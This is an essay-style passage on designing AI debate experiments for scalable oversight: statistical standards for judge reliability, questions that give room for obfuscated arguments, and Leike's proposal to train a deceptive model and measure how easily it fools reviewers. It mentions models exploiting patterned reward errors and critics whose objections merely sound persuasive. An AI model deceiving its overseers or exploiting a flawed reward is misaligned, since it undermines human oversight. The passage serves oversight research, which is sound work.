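In 2025, Barnes and Irving discussed how to improve debate experiments in the comments on prover-estimator debate. Barnes wanted to test whether informed, well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate reach the right answer very reliably. Most studies instead test whether debate beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin, which takes many debates, so each one has to be cheap and shallow. Irving agreed, and had recently told a colleague that this high standard set Barnes's 2019 trials apart from some later experiments.

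The arithmetic supports her. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference like the one at NYU, where judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, researchers need about 260 sessions of each kind at the usual level of significance. To show that a method is more than 90% reliable, they need only 29 debates, provided that the judge is right every time. If the true reliability were 90% or less, the chance of such a run would be at most

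$$0.9^{29} \approx 4.7\%$$

A method that is right 84% of the time would have less than a 1% chance of passing this test by luck. With so few debates, the researchers could spend days on each.

The same result can count as a success or a failure depending on the standard. The NYU group counted its 84% accuracy as a success because the baseline did worse, and Khan and colleagues did the same with their 88%. Both results would have missed the target of more than 90% that OpenAI's physics team set in 2019. The stricter standard seems right for training, because a reward that is wrong in one case out of six gives a model many chances to exploit it if the errors follow a pattern.

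Besides setting a high standard, a test must give the method's known weakness a chance to appear. Few questions about short stories leave room for an obfuscated argument. Irving wanted new sets of questions that would, and another participant in the discussion suggested asking whether a textbook uses one particular theorem to prove another. Only the debaters see the textbook's proof. The dishonest debater can present a different correct proof, so the honest one has to explain why the textbook would not have used it.

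Such questions still need an answer key. Leike wanted tests that would work without one, because the task he cared about was alignment research, on which experts disagree. He told AXRP that researchers could plant flaws, as in OpenAI's critique experiments, or train a deceptive model and measure how much effort it takes to make it fool the reviewers. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, had asked whether training might produce critics whose objections merely sound good to people. Leike thought this was one of the key questions about scalable oversight, and he proposed the deceptive model as a way to measure it. If a little training were enough to fool well-equipped reviewers, it would be hard to blame the result on weak models.

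Finally, the method's supporters would have to say in advance which result would make them stop. The physics team had a clear target, but whenever a set of rules missed it, the researchers wrote another rule. For a decisive negative result, they would also have needed to agree on how many times they could add a rule.
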